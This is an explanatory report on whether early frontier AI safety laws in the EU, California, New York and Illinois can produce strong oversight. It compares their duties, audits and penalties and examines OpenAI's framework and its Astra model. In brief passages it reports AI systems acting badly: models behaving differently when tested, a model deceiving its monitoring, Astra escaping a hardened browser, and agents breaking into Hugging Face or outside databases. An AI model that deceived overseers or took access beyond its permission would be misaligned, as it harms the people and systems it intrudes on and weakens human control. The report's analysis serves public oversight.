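# Whether early AI safety laws can produce strong safety systems, and how long that takes

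## What would count as a strong AI safety system?

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. They aim to prevent rare but severe harm, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or an AI system that nobody can bring back under control. The European Union passed the first in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have followed. Most of these laws require developers to write and follow their own safety plans, while governments and private auditors are still developing the means to check those plans. Whether such laws can grow into systems that reliably prevent serious harm, and how long that would take, depends a good deal on how we define a strong system.

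### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than one year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests, so a model that led in early 2025 probably no longer qualifies by late 2026.

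A safety framework is a developer's written plan for which risks it tests for, at what level of danger it acts, and what it then does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Most such plans rest on conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example. At "High", the company must have security controls and safeguards in place, and at "Critical", it must halt further development until those protections meet a stricter standard. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. It covers models that the company has released and, for some risks, models that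 it runs only internally.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model some software with a known security hole and record whether the model finds and exploits it. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. They also report that models can increasingly tell tests from real use and behave differently in the two.

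In an audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that the public cannot see. This differs from an evaluation, which a developer can run on its own model without outside oversight. If a developer promised in its safety framework that a safety team would approve every release, an auditor would read the approval emails and board minutes, interview the staff who signed, and try to find out whether anyone had narrowed the tests to meet a launch date.

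Verification is the narrower task of establishing that a particular claim is true without taking the developer's word for it. Brundage and colleagues give the example of training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building a model. The developer declares a figure, and the verifier compares it with the logs of the machines that did the work. The figure can matter a great deal because some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of compute.

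Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in such industries maintain the document from first design through to decommissioning. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, that tests show this, and that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The last claim is the hard one to establish. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future models with more dangerous capabilities, and both developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review safety cases.

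### Safeguards inside the company, and the system outside it

The term "AI safety" covers both the technical safeguards inside companies and the public system that oversees them. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, monitor the models' reasoning, and protect the models' files from theft. Bengio and colleagues judge that these safeguards are improving, though users can still sometimes extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The public system consists of the laws, regulators, auditors and reporting channels that make sure the safeguards exist and work. This report is about whether early laws can produce a strong public system.

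A company may have excellent safeguards in a country with no AI safety law, but it may drop them the following year. Laws also cannot produce safeguards that nobody knows how to build, which limits what any public system can achieve.

The usual argument against simply trusting AI companies is about incentives more than honesty. A developer decides whether its own product is too dangerous to sell while also competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a release early. A company that delays a launch for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Minimum safety requirements for all developers would ease that problem, and at least one large developer now asks for them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs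 officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements because no company, industry or government could manage alone. He is an interested party, and agreeing that rules should be mandatory leaves open how demanding they should be.

### Five tests

Brundage and colleagues name three things that frontier AI safety needs: standards for what is safe enough, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do. These are a sensible core, but they largely leave out what happens after something goes wrong and whether following the standards makes anyone safer. A fuller list has five tests.

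1. **A binding minimum standard.** The law sets a floor that a developer cannot lower by rewriting its own plan.
2. **An independent check with real access.** Somebody whom the developer does not control can examine internal records, staff and models, including unreleased ones.
3. **Incident reporting that leads to changes.** Developers report serious failures to an authority, and a rule, a safeguard or a test changes as a result.
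4. **Power to stop unsafe work.** A public authority can delay, restrict or halt a model before the harm occurs, and can do so quickly.
5. **Evidence that harm falls.** Data show that serious harm, or the chance of it, is lower than it would have been without the system.

The first test matters because an audit is only as good as the standard behind it. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before a release, an auditor can confirm the claim and learn nothing useful. There is some encouraging evidence on the second test. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. This shows that outside testers can catch individual flaws when a company gives them access, but not that they would catch most flaws or that a reluctant company would give them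 access. What counts as "real" access is also a matter of degree, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for it, called AI Assurance Levels.

A strong safety system includes incident reporting because prevention will sometimes fail; Bommasani and colleagues accept that even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm. A report that the government receives but does not act on does not pass the test. A strong system also needs the power to stop unsafe work. A company may commit in its framework to halting development at some level of danger, but the company itself decides whether it has reached that level. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

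The fifth test is hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of success. Laws passed, institutes founded and frameworks published are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell what any of them prevented. Bank regulators turned the goal of safe banks into required ratios of capital to risky assets, which an auditor can calculate. AI regulators have no accepted equivalent. Bengio and colleagues say there is limited evidence that current risk management works in the real world, partly because there is so little incident reporting and monitoring. A system that fails the third test will therefore tend to lack the data needed to pass the fifth.

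The rarity of catastrophes makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in any year is 5% without a law, and that a good law halves it to 2.5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 60% if the law does nothing and about 78% if it works. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for the law, since it is only about 1.3 times as likely if the law works. Getting an answer sooner requires looking at more common events, such as near misses, security breaches, or the share of test attacks that get past a safeguard. Even these can mislead, since the number of reported incidents may rise simply because people have started reporting them.

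### What checking adds

A small calculation with invented figures shows why independent checks deserve so much weight. Suppose a rule covers 80% of possible dangerous failures, checks detect 30% of the covered failures, and somebody acts on half of those detected. The share of dangerous failures that gets corrected is 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 12%. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Illustrative case | Covered by the rule | Detected, of those covered | Acted on, of those detected | Corrected overall |
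|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Rule covers every failure | 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Somebody acts on every finding | 80% | 30% | 100% | 24% |
| Checks detect far more | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |

Because the factors multiply, improving the weakest one brings the largest gains. A legislature could spend years widening the rule to cover every dangerous failure and move the result from 12% to 15%. Raising detection to 90% would triple the result. The best factor to improve depends on the starting figures, so a country with excellent inspectors but a timid regulator would do better to work on the regulator.

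The calculation also treats the three factors as independent, which they are not. Suppose there are 100 dangerous failures, and at the starting point checks find 24 and somebody acts on 12. If the responsible office has only enough staff to handle 12 cases, it will still handle 12 when better checks find 72. Deterrence works in the opposite direction, because developers who expect an outside examination may fix problems before anyone looks, and those repairs never appear in the table. Brundage and colleagues expect some effect like this, but they present it as a possibility and do not measure it.

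### Four intervals

"How long will it take?" has at least four answers, depending on which stretch of time one has in mind.

The first interval runs from the passage of a law to the day its duties take effect. Legislators write that date into the law, so this interval is the easiest to forecast, although they can change the date. The second interval runs from that day until an outsider with access to non-public information first checks whether a developer complies. It could be short if willing and qualified auditors already exist, or last indefinitely if the law never requires a check.

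The third interval, from a first check to routine checks, is long and easy to underestimate. Checks are routine only if every covered developer is checked on a regular schedule and again after major changes. Brundage and colleagues think AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring in between. A successful pilot at one cooperative company shows very little about the workforce needed for all this.

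The last interval runs from routine checks to a measured effect on harm. It requires comparable data collected over a long enough period to distinguish a working system from good luck. Judging by the calculation for the quiet decade, it could be the longest of the four intervals.

The intervals can overlap, so the total may be shorter than their sum. Auditors can practise on volunteers before any legal duty takes effect, and researchers can start collecting incident data at once. This total excludes the time spent writing the law. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

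### The evidence dilemma

Because of that mismatch in speed, lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about the risks they create. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Legislating early and waiting both carry risks. Thresholds based on training compute show how an early rule can become outdated. They offer a simple way to decide which models need extra precautions, but developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more compute when the model answers a question, which a threshold that counts only training compute may miss. The danger of waiting has also become easier to see. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International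 Peace (2026), notes that there are now documented cases of risks once dismissed as hypothetical, including models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The two errors are arguably unequal, since a legislature can repeal a bad rule but cannot undo some kinds of harm, though bad rules can also be hard to repeal. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early choices create lasting path dependence, which is as much a reason to avoid setting the wrong safety requirements as it is to set requirements early.

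The four intervals also matter when a legislature is deciding whether to wait for proof before it acts. A legislature that waits will have only a law at first, with everything from the first duty to the first routine check still to come. If building the checks takes years, protection will arrive years after the proof.

One option is to pass an early law mainly to produce evidence. As Ziosi and her co-authors describe California's approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers later use the results to write better rules. Early mistakes do less harm under this strategy, but it depends on public bodies actually verifying the claims. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and until someone can check their disclosures, lawmakers will be writing the next rules largely from the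 companies' own accounts.

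## What do the first laws require, and from when?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to test for severe risks and reduce them, and a voluntary code recommends a safety framework as the way to do this. The table compares these laws with two Californian laws on auditors and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The table gives training compute in arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

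| Law | Covers | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; safety duties above 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | AI Office, when it chooses to | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
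| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No routine check; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | No routine audit; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
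| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Auditor whom the developer hires; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state; optional credential as an independent verification organization | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
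| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a board committee, an outside auditor | The outside auditor | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Three states, one template

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted most of SB 53's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three states.

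The shared definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws aim at "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

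A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft and the risks of using a model inside the company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the Californian and New York frameworks identical, which is true in substance, but the wording differs slightly. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This difference might help New York reject a vague plan, but nobody has tried yet.

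Developers with less revenue have lighter duties. If they train a model above the compute threshold, they must publish a basic report (including its release date, languages and intended uses), tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a very capable model on investors' money would not face a fine under those clauses for failing to report. Only each state's attorney general can enforce the laws against large developers, and members of the public cannot sue under these provisions, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

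The states also share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- unauthorised access to, or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

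On a plain reading, if a model broke into another company's network and injured nobody, its developer would not have to report the break-in unless the damage was catastrophic or the model had also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

### What New York and Illinois add

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York shortened the deadline to 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Both states require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

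New York also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's financial regulator, to run the law. The large developers each pay a share of its costs. The office may write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, including plans for what a developer shares after an incident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable general power. But SB 53 protects employees who work on critical risks when they report dangers or violations, and the RAISE Act has no such section.

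Illinois's law includes both the whistleblower protection and the 72-hour deadline. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it goes significantly further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent third party to audit compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a competent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have experience of using experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

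The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The statute sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer could hire an auditor in 2028 and receive the first report some time later.

### The European rules and the Code of Practice

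The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These companies must all keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The safety duties apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

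Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold. The American states would have to amend their statutes to do either, although California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

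Article 55 requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. Article 55 imposes the duty to reduce risk directly, while the American state laws impose it only through the developer's own framework.

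The Act does not specify how much testing or risk reduction is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance some other way. When the Code opened for signature, Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

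A company that signs that chapter agrees to write a framework, to consider four risks for every covered model (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and to send the AI Office a report on each model. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

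The Code's rules on reporting incidents are also stricter than the states'. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody gets hurt, whereas in California, New York and Illinois developers have to report it in its own right only if it leads to death or injury.

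The Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after these duties took effect, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Omnibus, an amending law from July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these dates. Under Article 111, providers still have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before August 2025.

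The European fines can also be much larger. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine is $300 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of that turnover, so the state's attorney general would have to prove 300 violations, each fined at the maximum, to reach the same sum. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so an aggressive attorney general might treat every missed requirement or every non-compliant model as a separate one.

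### New York's registration date, and the order in which duties arrive

Press accounts are inconsistent about when developers must register in New York. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) first reported that registration would be compulsory from November 2026, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* also gave November at first. Both articles later gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

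New York's RAISE Act requires companies to register from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect according to the New York State Senate's text. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* both give 1 January as the deadline. The state opened its online portal in November, which lets companies file early. The two dates were probably confused because the governor's September announcement combined the opening of the portal with the start of the duty.

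Legislators have allowed much more time for duties that require outside checks than for duties to publish documents. Developers can write documents quickly, partly because most of the leading ones already had frameworks. California gave developers about three months after the signature of SB 53 to publish their frameworks. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, about nine months before its duties apply, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, the first audit duty starts almost 18 months after the signature. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine model providers until two years later.

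### California's two laws on auditors

California does not require audits of frontier developers, but it has started to regulate the people who might carry them out. The governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (described in a legal summary published by Mondaq).

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without being on it. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anybody who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the same subject at the audited company. The auditor must report the limits of the audit as well as the findings, and must keep its records for at least ten years.

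Under SB 813, an auditor that shows the state it has expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but they have a modest legal reason to do so. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is unclear how much weight courts will give this fact. The governor has since ordered the state to open the register and set the criteria for IVOs during 2027, ahead of the original timetable.

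### The White House accord, Britain and China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". On paper, it adds an external auditor, which the state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require. But a company that disagreed with its auditor could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

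Britain has no frontier AI law, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only if their developers agree.

China has binding rules, but they mostly address other dangers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with regulators. In practice this gives officials a say before a chatbot reaches the Chinese public, a power American regulators lack. But the assessment focuses on prohibited content. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model kept inside a Chinese laboratory.

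### One release, step by step

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code. In January 2027 it begins a training run that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to use the model internally from April and release it in Europe and the United States in June.

1. **Before training.** Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. It needs a current disclosure statement in both New York and Illinois, naming its major owners and its contact people, and it must pay its share of each state's costs. California has no registration. The developer must already have a published framework that satisfies California and New York.

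2. **During internal use.** Every three months, the developer sends California, New York and Illinois a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The states keep these summaries confidential. In California it can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change.

3. **The decision to release.** The developer tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds in its framework and decides whether its precautions are adequate. Under the EU's Code it also arranges outside evaluations, unless an exception applies, and prepares a model report for the AI Office. None of these laws makes it wait for approval.

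4. **Release day.** No later than the moment of release, the developer publishes a transparency report on its website for the three states. This summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The system card that companies commonly publish with a new model can serve as the report, although Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format. The EU separately requires a public summary of the training data.

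5. **After an incident.** Suppose that on a Monday morning the developer learns that the model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that meets the states' definition. New York and Illinois must have a report by Thursday morning. California can wait another 12 days. Whether the EU's deadlines apply depends on what harm or security breach followed.

6. **The following year.** From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires a framework of its own, which can probably be the same document. The developer must also hire an auditor that year. By then the model may have been on the market for more than a year without any compulsory outside audit.

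If the developer had released the same model in June 2026, only the Californian and European duties would have applied, and the Commission could not yet have fined the developer.

### Who sets the standard?

The table applies three of the five tests for a strong safety system to each law.

| Law | Binding minimum standard | Independent check | Power to stop unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly, at the AI Office's discretion | Yes, on paper |
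| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Only for failure to register |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Partly, from 2028 | Only for failure to register |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | For auditors only | Available, but not required | No |
| White House accord | No | Promised, but not enforceable | No |

California, New York and Illinois set a binding minimum for what large developers must disclose, but they let each company set its own safety standard. Suppose a company promises in its framework to halt development if a model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. If the company breaks that promise, the attorney general can sue. But if it first rewrites the framework to require closer monitoring instead of a halt, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The publicity may embarrass the company, and a misleading justification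 would be unlawful, but neither prevents the change.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment in March 2026 repealed that version and replaced it with one that has no such ban.

The EU comes closer, because a developer that rewrites its own plan must still assess and reduce systemic risk. Yet companies that sign the Code still define the levels of risk they will accept. It will be hard to know how much the EU requires at minimum until the Commission or a court rules that a particular company's precautions were inadequate.

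### Where nobody outside has to look

A developer can comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act without letting an independent examiner see its internal records. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the laws set no minimum amount of outside testing. New York has founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers. The centre could become a useful check on the quality of those frameworks. But the RAISE Act gives it no right to enter a company or examine an unreleased model, so it would need the company's cooperation to see anything beyond the documents.

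Illinois is the only state to require an outside audit, and the audit has limits. Auditors have a right to "materials", but the Illinois General Assembly did not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models. An auditor could argue that these are reasonably necessary, and a developer could disagree. The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, so the separate duty to report incidents to the state is formally outside its scope. Most importantly, the auditor measures the company against its own framework, so a developer with a weak one could pass every year.

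California's laws will set independence rules for auditors and give some of them a state credential, but no frontier developer has to hire these auditors. Illinois will require developers to use auditors a year before auditor registration becomes compulsory in California. If the same firms audit in both states, California's conflict-of-interest rules may improve the Illinois audits, although neither state's law guarantees this.

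In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. No American state provides access this strong. Stan noted that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. But the Act does not require the Office to examine every covered developer on a regular schedule, so its effect depends heavily on how often the Office uses these powers.

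### Who can stop a dangerous model?

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. No other law compared here contains an explicit power to take a frontier model off the market because it is dangerous. But the Commission acts on evidence, which takes time to gather, and a recall would do little about copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. After withdrawing a model from the European market, the developer could also still use it in its American offices.

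New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works like a licence, except that the state does not assess the model's safety before accepting the form. A developer that files accurate paperwork and pays on time therefore meets the requirement even if its model is dangerous. The specific penalty for not having a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

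California has no equivalent condition. Its attorney general, like those of New York and Illinois, can seek a fine after a violation. A court might order more under other laws, but the frontier AI statutes give no official the power to halt a model that complies with its developer's own framework but turns out to be unsafe.

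## Can the laws rely on the companies' own safety frameworks?

California, New York and Illinois enforce whatever safety plan a large developer writes for itself. One advantage is that the people who know the models best write the rules for them. But such a law protects the public only as well as the plan does, and only if the company follows the plan and doesn't weaken it when it becomes expensive. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging, although at least one framework has slowed a company that had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

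### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is among the more detailed of these plans. Under it, OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

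Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning scores that they chose in advance. If the results are unclear, they can order a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

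A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard and measure how well the safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

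Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote at any of these steps. OpenAI's standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not quantify "sufficiently". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The state laws' threshold for a catastrophe is much lower, so an attack that killed 500 people could meet it without counting as severe harm in OpenAI's main safety plan. The company says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

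The tests can miss problems too. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI sensibly suspended access and wrote new tests, but employees had already started using the model.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached "Critical"

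In 2025, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had no such model then, and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

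OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this threshold. It tightened security and began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent. It also paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work on Astra continued.

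On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The company announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI arguably kept its word. It acted on a suspicion, before it had proof. It accepted real burdens, including monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept the most powerful cyber functions from ordinary users, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When the slowdown began, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as a requirement of the framework.

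The argument that OpenAI broke its framework rests on the word "halt". OpenAI slowed development and paused parts of it, but restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally called Astra Critical. Whether this broke the framework depends on what counts as having "specified" Critical safeguards. If a company can satisfy the clause by writing down some stricter controls, a halt could last only a few hours.

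The promised update had apparently not arrived either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. When OpenAI applied the threshold two weeks later, it mentioned no new version. It seems to have worked out what "good enough" meant for its most dangerous model while preparing to release it.

In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to trick Astra into cyber misuse, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other filters can still stop requests that Astra does not refuse, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed. But OpenAI had not published a required refusal rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% is a pass.

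OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it already used in its released products would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If so, the company had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own tests.

### How good are the frameworks?

For the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

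The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| What the graders looked at | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
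| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that legislators could demand much more than most companies now promise. Governance has the most room for improvement, and appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit does not require a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

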